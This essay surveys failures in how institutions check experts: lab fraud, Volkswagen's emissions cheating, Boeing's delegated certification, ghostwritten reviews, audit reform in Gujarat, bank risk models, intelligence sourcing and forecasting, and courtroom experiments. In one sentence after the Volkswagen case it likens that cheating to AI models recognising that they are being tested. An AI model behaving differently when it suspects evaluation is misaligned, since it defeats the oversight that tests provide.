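In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, became suspicious of a rat study that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) had done on the painkiller naproxen. IBT, an Illinois company, performed more than a third of the country's toxicity tests by common estimates. Investigators found that it had invented results and replaced dead animals with new ones without recording it. In a room employees called the Swamp, a faulty watering system soaked the cages and many animals died. Some bodies were too decomposed to examine. American and Canadian regulators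 had to recheck hundreds of IBT's pesticide studies and found most invalid. A jury convicted three former executives in 1983.

Until then, regulators had mostly accepted a laboratory's final report as an honest account of what it had done. The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. A laboratory must write a plan for each study and name one person responsible for it. It must also keep the raw data and specimens, have a separate unit check the work, and admit government inspectors. An inspector should be able to trace a single rat from its arrival to the final table of results.

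These rules make it much harder to fake a study, but they do not guarantee that it could detect a danger. A laboratory could follow all of them while using too low a dose, or a strain of rat that rarely develops the relevant tumour.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests of its diesel cars, even though the measurements were genuine. Regulators tested the cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and it turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and down on the road.

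Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulators tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

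Good laboratory practice would not have caught this, because an inspector would have found honest technicians and accurate instruments. The mistake was to assume that a car behaves on the road as it does in the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would add tests that manufacturers could not predict, and from 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a road test as well. A similar problem arises when AI models recognise that they are probably being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness), even if nobody programmed them to cheat.

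### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of this checking for it. These employees know the aircraft better than the agency does, but the manufacturer pays them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX.

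The aircraft had a new system, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

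In 2020 a US House committee reported on an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the surveyed employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived potential undue pressure. A law passed that December required the FAA to approve these employees individually and forbade manufacturers to interfere with their work. It also required manufacturers to tell the agency about systems like MCAS.

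Delegation like this can be sensible, as in Dessein's model, but only if the client knows that the expert's bias is small. The FAA apparently did not know how much Boeing's commercial interests were affecting the information it received. The agency had also given up some of the expertise it would have needed to find out.

### Hidden authors of a glyphosate review

Disclosure rules are less demanding than inspection, since they only require researchers to say who paid for the work and who did it. Even so, a breach can go uncorrected for years. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro that concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit revealed an internal email in which a Monsanto employee suggested writing another paper for outside scientists, who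 "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

The journal retracted the review in November 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). In the notice, the editor Martin van den Berg mainly objected that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being named as authors. He also criticised the review for basing its conclusions about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. Other papers had cited the review more than 600 times by the time it was retracted. Van den Berg said that nobody had complained to him directly until 2025, when the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction.

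Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the article's acknowledgments had thanked the company's scientists for their contributions. In 2026, 66 scientists and others called for the journal to reinstate the article. Some of them work for or have retired from chemical companies and consultancies, but many are academics, including David Eaton, the lead author of the toxicology guide for American judges. The group argued in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues) that the editor had identified no scientific error. They said that competitors owned the missing studies and Monsanto had no right to share them, and pointed out that regulators who later saw all the data reached similar conclusions.

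Their argument about later reviews has some merit, but one of the reviews they cite, a 2016 paper with Williams as lead author, has a similar flaw. Its journal published a correction in 2018 because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement. The retraction means that readers should not treat the 2000 article as independent confirmation of Monsanto's own claims, but it does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. The article's lack of independence matters less to an agency that examines the original studies than to a doctor or judge who relies on reviews. Borgert and colleagues report that the European Food Safety Authority said ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment.

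### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

It is hard to learn from scandals how well a reform works, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reform properly, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court there had ordered the most polluting factories to submit yearly audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

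The system had reasonable safeguards on paper: auditors needed qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories usually paid about $480 for an audit, while measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant cost around $800, which suggested that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

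The experiment covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid auditors from a common pool, at a fixed rate of about $900.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen, but not where or when.
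4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned about $1,050 per audit, while the worst quarter earned $700.

Towards the end, the engineers also made unannounced visits to factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that only 41% did. A suspiciously high 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

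Under the new system, this figure dropped by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely high readings under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped such readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reason to think the readings were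 real.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They expected the changes to work together. A factory can still bribe a randomly chosen auditor if nobody checks the readings, and checks do less good if the auditor needs the factory to hire him again.

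In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state. India's national audit rules of 2025 also require random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Random assignment alone might achieve less than the full package did. The same researchers also studied more frequent government inspections, which brought only modest improvements at considerable cost. An AI company that chooses and pays its own outside assessors creates much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old system.

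### Banks that measure their own risk

Bank regulators went further than most by letting banks calculate how strict their own rules should be. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which many countries adopted around 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

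Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks there switched to their own models gradually, so the researchers could compare loans under the new rules with loans still under the old ones. The default rates that banks estimated for regulators were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often, although the banks' models rated them as safer for regulatory purposes. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had told the regulator.

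Matthew Plosser and João Santos found similar behaviour in the United States by comparing banks' risk estimates for large loans they had made jointly. The estimates for each loan should have been close because the borrower was the same, but banks with less capital, which had more to gain from looking safe, tended to report lower risks.

How quickly a regulator can check the estimates seems to matter. Defaults on loans may take years to appear, whereas a bank that estimates its possible trading losses for tomorrow will know its actual result tomorrow night. Under the trading rules, too many losses above the estimate led to higher capital requirements. Christophe Pérignon and colleagues examined 7,354 trading days at Canadian banks and found only two on which losses exceeded the estimates. Accurate estimates would have produced about 74, so these banks were overstating their risk. But daily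 feedback does not always make banks cautious. Taylor Begley and colleagues found that banks understated their trading risk more when their capital was low, presumably because they needed the immediate capital relief more than they feared a later penalty.

In 2017 the international committee behind the Basel rules agreed to limit how much banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. The risk-weighted total of a bank's loans and other assets, which determines its required capital, must eventually be at least 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard formulas. This floor limits the damage from an overly optimistic model without requiring the regulator to find the mistake. But a bank whose loans really are much safer than the formulas assume must also hold the extra capital.

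## Inquiries and accuracy records from intelligence analysis

Unlike a bank regulator, who can demand to see the loans, an intelligence analyst often has to judge a report from a source whose name she doesn't know, in a country she can't visit. The source may secretly be working for the other side. Most of the public evidence on how well intelligence services handle such reports comes from inquiries into their failures. A few researchers have also scored large numbers of ordinary forecasts for accuracy, and their results give a rather different picture.

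### Grading a secret report

Many services grade reports with some version of the Admiralty Code. It dates from 1939, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Dealing with fake news*, when a new director of British naval intelligence found it intolerable that reports reached him with no clear indication of their value. His division began to give each source a letter and each piece of information a number. Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues (2010), in *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, set out the version that NATO adopted:

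| Source reliability | Information credibility |
| --- | --- |
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The officer who grades a report is supposed to judge the letter and the number separately. The letter depends on the source's past reports, and the number depends on how well this report fits what the service already knows.

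Suppose a source reports that a brigade will move to the border on Friday. A grade of B2 means that the service has used this source successfully before, though some doubt remains in particular cases, and that earlier reports make the move likely, but nobody can guarantee they came from a different source. With that guarantee, the report would be a B1. A grade of F6 means that the service has never used the source and has no way to judge the claim, though the report may still be true. A defector's first report could be the best intelligence of the year, but he starts at F however convincing he seems, because he has no record. A report can also be graded E1, if independent sources confirm what a known liar has said, or A5, if a trusted agent contradicts everything else in the file.

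*From Unreliable Sources*, a paper on reports from human sources, points out that the code has no rule for combining the letter with the number. Bayes' theorem would supply one. If a source is right 80% of the time, their report would make an evenly balanced claim 80% likely, but would raise a claim that seemed 5% likely to only 17%. A reader who sees only the letter B may believe both reports equally. Graders also seem to give most sources a B2, perhaps because it makes a report look valuable without sounding overconfident. Psychologists have tested how consistently analysts read the grades.

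A letter based on past accuracy also ignores how much each report mattered. Ulicny and colleagues note that a source who correctly reports that a man is in a café gets as much credit as one who correctly reports that an army is about to invade. The code was designed for a fairly small set of familiar sources. If most reports come from strangers, most grades will be F6, and analysts can conclude nothing from them.

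The code's best feature is that a report needs independent confirmation to be rated 1. *From Unreliable Sources* shows how powerful such confirmation can be, using the example of an analyst who wants a seven-digit number. She asks a source who can't remember it to guess, and then a second source, who guesses the same number. If neither has influenced the other, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million, so she can be nearly certain the number is right even though both sources are unreliable. But first she has to rule out that both were repeating a familiar number, such as a taxi company's.

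### Curveball

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme. They issued this judgement in a National Intelligence Estimate, a report meant to represent their joint view. The judgement rested largely on a claim that Iraq was producing germs in mobile plants, and nearly all the evidence for that claim came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. After the invasion, investigators found no such plants. In 2005 a presidential commission published an account of what had gone wrong.

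Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, controlled Curveball and would not let the Americans question him. As the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* explains, the BND passed his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a Pentagon agency. The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, but its staff did not try to find out whether he was honest. They saw themselves as a conduit and thought that analysts validated a source by finding his information credible. The CIA's weapons analysts found it credible because it was detailed and technically sound. They used the credibility of the information, which the Admiralty Code grades with a number, to judge the reliability of the source, which it grades with a letter.

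The estimate passed this confusion on to its readers by describing Curveball as "credible". The word apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but a White House reader would naturally have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

The drafters also attributed the claim to four sources, but three of them had supplied only one report each. The DIA had declared one of these three a fabricator in May 2002, five months before the estimate. It had not recalled his report or attached the warning to it, so an analyst who found the report had to remember the warning. Another of the three withdrew his story in 2003. Satellite images confirmed that some buildings were where Curveball had placed them, but a CIA officer objected that this proved only that he had been there. After the invasion, CIA analysts took two captured trailers as evidence of a hidden programme. Part of the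 corroboration for Curveball's account came from Curveball himself, who recognised some of the trailers' components in photographs. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

Analysts explained away the evidence against Curveball. In 2001 two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile plants took at one site. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. When years of searching turned up no mobile plants, a CIA memorandum concluded that Iraq had hidden them well. But the searches were more likely to fail if the plants did not exist than if they were well hidden, so the failures should have lowered the analysts' confidence at least a little.

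Several people had doubts about Curveball before the war:

- In May 2000 an American official met him briefly and thought he had a hangover. He also spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.
- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
- That autumn, a representative of the service that controlled him told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. He added that his service would deny this in public.
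- In December a CIA officer argued at a heated meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball properly. A weapons analyst defended him and won the argument, and the written summary played down the doubts.
- On January 27, 2003 a CIA station abroad warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify his information.

Nine days after this last warning, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. Nobody had told him about the doubts. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, a senior German official insisted that his service had made clear it could not verify the claims. The division chief remembered warning John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, in person. McLaughlin denied knowing before the speech that the material probably came from a fabricator, and said he would never have let Powell use it if he had known.

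The division chief at first thought what he had heard at lunch was "no big deal", because he assumed there were plenty of other sources. Analysts outside the CIA knew how much depended on Curveball but did not see the messages about his behaviour. So the people with doubts often worked in different offices from the people who needed to hear them. But the commission thought analysts had accepted thin evidence mainly because they already believed Iraq had such weapons, and it put less of the blame on poor communication.

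The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq in 1998, the year he said he saw a fatal accident during a production run. The CIA withdrew his reports that May, and in 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

### How MI5 built trusted sources

The CIA found no evidence that anyone had directed Curveball. A hostile government can deceive people much more effectively than a lone liar, because it can first build trust by giving away true information. During the Second World War, MI5, the British security service, controlled practically all of Germany's agents in Britain and used them to deceive the Germans in an operation known as the Double-Cross system.

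The most successful of these agents was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard the British called Garbo. With his MI5 case officer he invented a network of 27 sub-agents and sent the Germans a lot of information. Much of it was true, but either harmless or too late to use. In November 1942, for example, he wrote to warn of the Allied landings in North Africa, and MI5 made sure the letter arrived just too late to help the Germans, who were impressed anyway. On June 9, 1944, three days after D-Day, he reported that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross.

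An honest German officer using the Admiralty Code would probably have given Garbo high grades on both scales. Garbo's record was good, and his invented sub-agents and other double agents seemed to confirm his reports. *From Unreliable Sources* warns that any grade based on past accuracy is open to this trick, and so is Herrmann's method of weighting advisers. The officer could have counted only the reports that had hurt the Allies, but there would have been too few to judge Garbo by. A better defence is a channel that the adversary does not control. The British had such a channel because they were reading many German signals, so they could see whether the Germans believed the deception.

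### Reforms after Iraq

After the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required common standards for analysis, which led to Intelligence Community Directive 203. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, lists the directive's nine standards of good analytic practice. They require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain why a judgement has changed or stayed the same. An office under the Director of National Intelligence checks finished reports against these standards. A companion directive on sourcing calls for a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of a report's sources. The DIA also began to attach fabrication notices to the reports they concern.

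The requirement to explain uncertainty is meant to keep readers from misinterpreting vague estimates. In 1961 American military planners thought the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as encouragement. Directive 203 now assigns probability ranges to such words, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Analysts are also supposed to keep the probability of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence.

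Estimates recorded dissent before the directive. The 2002 estimate included objections from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. This let whole agencies disagree in print, but the main doubts about Curveball came from a few officers inside the CIA, which supported the estimate. People are also less likely to dissent if they think they will lose their jobs for it. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that American intelligence staff are learning to keep quiet because of a recent campaign of firings and clearance revocations.

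Marcoci and colleagues tested in two experiments whether evaluators can apply the nine standards consistently. With basic training, evaluators agreed with each other more often, and their scores came closer to those of experts who knew how good the reasoning was. The experiments used self-contained puzzles and did not test whether reports that meet the standards are more accurate. That seems plausible, but a clear and well-sourced report can still be wrong. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Marcoci and colleagues quote, argued long before that "intelligence can be improved marginally, but not radically" by changing how analysts work, because decision-makers often make the worst mistakes.

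Directive 203 would have made it harder to hide how much the estimate relied on Curveball. It would have helped less in getting an operations officer's doubts to the analyst who needed them, because an evaluator can grade only the report she is given.

### Rival teams and official dissenters

Another way to challenge a fixed belief is to assign someone to argue against it. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let panels of outsiders write rival estimates from the same secret files the agency's analysts used. The best-known panel, Team B, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and studied the Soviet Union's strategic aims. Most of its members already believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat.

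Team B reasonably criticised the CIA for paying too much attention to Soviet hardware and too little to Soviet military doctrine. But several of its own estimates were much too high. It projected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had a working way to detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that the reason might be that a system was already in use but hidden. CIA analysts later reasoned about Iraq's mobile plants in much the same way.

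Team B challenged the CIA, but its members were not opposed to each other, and the government judging the contest was already arguing over how tough to be with Moscow. A second rival team that thought the CIA was too alarmist might have made the contest more informative. The CIA later concluded that its estimates from the following decade had exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernise.

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel after Israeli military intelligence had judged war unlikely. An official inquiry blamed, among other things, a fixed belief that Egypt would not fight until it had better aircraft and missiles. Military intelligence then set up a small, permanent review unit, often called the devil's advocate. Its officers can argue against any assessment and send their papers directly to senior decision-makers.

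The unit still existed when Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023. According to Israeli press reports, its head had written several papers in the preceding weeks questioning the belief that Hamas was deterred. If those reports are right, the unit did its job but did not change the outcome. The army also had a copy of a Hamas attack plan, and when a signals intelligence analyst warned that July that a Hamas exercise closely resembled it, a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

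Goldman's arithmetic suggests why. An officer whose job is to disagree will disagree whether the assessment is right or wrong, so a general learns nothing from the fact that he objects. Only his arguments can change the general's mind, and the general may be no better able to judge those than the original assessment. A sincere dissenter's objection is more informative, because she could have agreed. Rivals can also help by stating probabilities. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan, CIA analysts were mostly confident that he was there, and one put the probability at about 95%, while some members of a separate review team put it as low as 40%. President Obama concluded that the odds were about even and ordered the raid anyway. He knew how far his advisers disagreed, though he had no way to tell which of them was right.

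### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries are very good at reconstructing who knew what, but they usually start from a disaster. Few people investigate the occasions when trusting a single source worked, and without counting those, nobody can know how dangerous it is. The commission's account of Curveball is therefore not enough to show that nobody should rely on a single source. In 1973, for example, an Egyptian informant, Ashraf Marwan, correctly told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that war would begin the next day.

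Inquiries into intelligence failures can give a skewed picture of ignored warnings. In a large agency, almost every important source will have somebody who doubts it, and after a failure the investigators will find that person's emails. They don't look for the officers who doubted sources who turned out to be honest. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, report that many scholars and officials think critics of American intelligence have generalised from a handful of cases. They add that nobody can check this, because the agencies do not systematically score their estimates.

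An inquiry's terms of reference can exclude part of the explanation for a failure. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) complained that the American commission had not settled whether White House pressure helped cause the mistakes. Without that finding, Carnegie could not judge the commission's advice that policymakers should push the agencies harder. Marcoci and colleagues cite an email in which a CIA official told the man who had met Curveball that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". If he was right, better vetting would have made the estimate more honest but might not have prevented the war.

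Inquiries that blame an agency for one mistake can also push it into the opposite one. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) argue in *Judging political judgment* that the easiest response to public blame is to avoid repeating the last error, which only replaces missed threats with false alarms. The American assessment of Iraq fits this pattern. Agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War, and the commission found that this made analysts quicker to assume in 2002 that Iraq was hiding something.

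### Scoring ordinary forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, avoided these problems by scoring all the forecasts they could from a group of 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts' reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were outright forecasts. The analysts had given numerical probabilities for 1,943 of these, and the study scored the 1,514 that had clear outcomes and otherwise complete data. Two experts from outside the group decided what had happened.

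The accuracy measure was the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074, whereas always forecasting the events' overall frequency would have scored 0.24. About 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The analysts' main fault was excessive caution. The results suggest that their 75% forecasts should have been about 90%, and their 25% forecasts about 10%. Correcting all the forecasts in this way reduced their average distance from perfect calibration from about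 13 percentage points to 5. The correction was fitted to the same forecasts it improved, so it might work less well on new ones.

About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to be judged clearly right or wrong. When Mandel and Barnes included these with partial scores, the average score rose only to 0.090. The finished reports left the numbers out, so the ministers and officials who received this good advice could not see exactly how confident the analysts were.

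Tetlock and Mellers accept that the results are impressive but doubt that they show how good intelligence analysts are in general. Nearly all the forecasts (96%) looked less than a year ahead, and more than half were almost perfect. Many of the questions may therefore have been easy. One published example gives a 10% chance that either of two countries will start a war within six months. The Brier score also treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, so an analyst who was wrong only about the start of a world war would have an excellent score.

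The record is still useful, even though these objections seem right. A minister who knows that a group's short-term forecasts are usually correct, if slightly underconfident, knows more than an inquiry could tell him. But he shouldn't assume that the same analysts can predict a country's politics ten years ahead. In Philip Tetlock's earlier research, which included many long-range questions, the forecasts of even the best group of political experts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts.

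### Tournaments between analysts and volunteers

From 2011 to 2015 the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Teams of researchers recruited volunteers and competed to combine their forecasts most accurately. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin every year. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. Some participants were consistently more accurate than others, and these better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, better informed about politics and more open-minded. Training in probability and working in teams that discussed their reasons both improved accuracy. The project also put its best performers, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

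The project became famous for the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. The claim came from a 2013 newspaper column, and the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The nearest available study, by Goldstein and others, compared forecasts on 139 questions. The project's combined forecasts had errors about 35% lower than those of an internal prediction market, where American intelligence staff bet points on events. But the study used forecasts from the project's much larger pool of volunteers, so it was not about superforecasters, as Oliver, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out.

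The volunteers' and analysts' forecasts were also combined in different ways, which makes the two groups hard to compare fairly. The project polled its volunteers and used an algorithm to give more weight to the better forecasters, whereas the analysts traded on a market. When volunteers traded on a market too, their advantage seems to have been much smaller. The analysts also chose their own questions, so some may have been forecasting outside their expertise. The tournament did show that unpaid members of the public, without access to secret information, could forecast well enough to make the comparison with analysts worth debating. AI systems now enter similar contests.

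Researchers also compared the internal market with the agencies' written reports, using 99 forecasts from 41 reports. Experienced analysts read each report and estimated the probability it implied for each forecast. On average, the market was 30 percentage points away from what happened, and the analysts' estimates were 42 points away. This gap may reflect how hard the reports were to interpret more than what the people who wrote them believed. Before estimating what the reports implied, the analysts had given their own forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's by Brier score. Their estimates of what the reports implied were less accurate than their own forecasts and strongly correlated with them. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two analysts had considered, their readings of the same report differed by 50 points or more.

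A president reading the report would also have had to guess what it was forecasting, which is a serious problem even if the analysts who wrote it were excellent forecasters. The ambiguity also makes a track record much harder to compile, because nobody can score a forecast without deciding what it was. Intelligence agencies have had the tools to fix this for years. They sponsored two systems for combining forecasts between 2010 and 2020, but Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the agencies had struggled to make such methods a regular part of their analysis.

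## Controlled experiments with judges, jurors and analysts

Every device for handling expert testimony depends on people who can use it. A judge has to recognise an unreliable method, a juror has to follow a cross-examination, and an analyst has to know what a grade of B2 means. Court records and inquiries rarely show how well people do these things, because often nobody knows which evidence was sound. Experimenters know which evidence is sound because they write it and choose its flaws.

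### Judges as gatekeepers

Under *Daubert*, judges may consider whether an expert's theory can be tested and how often the expert's method errs. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 American state judges and found that only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the requirement that some possible observation could prove a theory wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. The judges gave more weight to general acceptance than to the other criteria. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports that 91% of state judges in a national survey thought gatekeeping was an appropriate role for them, but only 52% thought their education had prepared them for it.

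A judge who can't define an error rate might still recognise a bad study. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested this with Florida state judges in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*. The judges read about a psychologist who wanted to testify in a sexual harassment case about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of the study. Others read about a version that had no control group, had a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result), or could have been influenced by the experimenter's expectations.

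Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the testimony, and neither the study's quality nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal affected their decisions. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did, but they were no better at judging the study without a control group or the one with possible experimenter bias.

In 2019, Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera gave 111 judges a case about an intelligence test. The judges admitted the testimony at high rates, regardless of whether the test was reliable or whether the psychologist already had an expectation about the result. The admission rate in the other experiment was only 17%, but judges' decisions didn't depend on the quality of the science there either, so the low rate may not reflect careful gatekeeping. The 2019 experiment had only about 37 judges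 for each version of the evidence, so it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in admission rates.

Judges seem to know more about forensic science than lawyers or laypeople do. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), from CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, describes a national survey in which judges considered DNA the most reliable kind of forensic evidence and bitemarks and shoeprints the least. They underestimated the error rates of most methods, but less than lawyers or laypeople did. Judges with more training also reported excluding more evidence, but the survey can't show whether they excluded the right evidence.

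### Sensitivity and general scepticism

A safeguard can make people better at distinguishing sound evidence from flawed evidence, which psychologists call sensitivity. It can also make them believe less of everything, which is general scepticism. Suppose jurors hear 100 experts with sound studies and 100 with flawed ones:

| | Sound experts believed | Flawed experts believed | Correct judgements out of 200 |
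| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| Safeguard that increases sensitivity | 80 | 30 | 150 |
| Safeguard that increases general scepticism | 50 | 30 | 120 |

A judgement is correct if the jurors believe a sound expert or disbelieve a flawed one. Both safeguards cut the number of flawed experts whom jurors believe from 60 to 30. But the sceptical jurors also reject 30 more sound experts, so they are right no more often than before. An experiment that uses only flawed testimony can't distinguish the two effects, because it would find the same drop in both cases.

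General scepticism helps when most experts are wrong. It would raise the number of correct judgements from 88 to 136 if only 20 of the 200 experts had sound studies, but lower it from 152 to 104 if 180 did. An institution therefore needs some idea of how good its advisers usually are to know whether scepticism is useful. The increase in sensitivity would help in both cases.

### Cross-examination and opposing experts

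In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reviews three decades of her research on these questions. Jurors had trouble with the same kinds of flaws that judges missed. Cross-examination by a scientifically informed lawyer helped them recognise a missing control group, but not a study's failure to measure what it was supposed to measure. Cross-examination also failed in the 2019 intelligence-test case, which Chorn and Kovera gave to 192 mock jurors as well. Even in versions where the expert admitted that her expectations about the children could have made the test invalid, jurors did not take proper account of the problem.

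Real cross-examination may be less helpful than the experimenters' version, because a lawyer has to find the flaw first. When Kovera and her colleagues gave lawyers the same studies that the Florida judges had read, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the study made no difference. The lawyers rarely planned questions about the studies' real flaws, and they challenged the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones, so a juror could not have learned much from the fact that a lawyer objected.

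Opposing experts often made jurors more sceptical in general. In 2008 Lora Levett and Kovera varied the quality of a defence expert's research in a written criminal trial, and whether a prosecution expert opposed him. Adding the second expert made jurors doubt both experts and convict more often, even when the defence expert's research was sound. Jurors were no better at telling sound research from flawed research when the prosecution expert specifically addressed the other's methods. In a later experiment by Angela Jones and Kovera, an opposing expert did make jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research, by using a visual demonstration to show them the flaws and explain why these undermined the conclusion.

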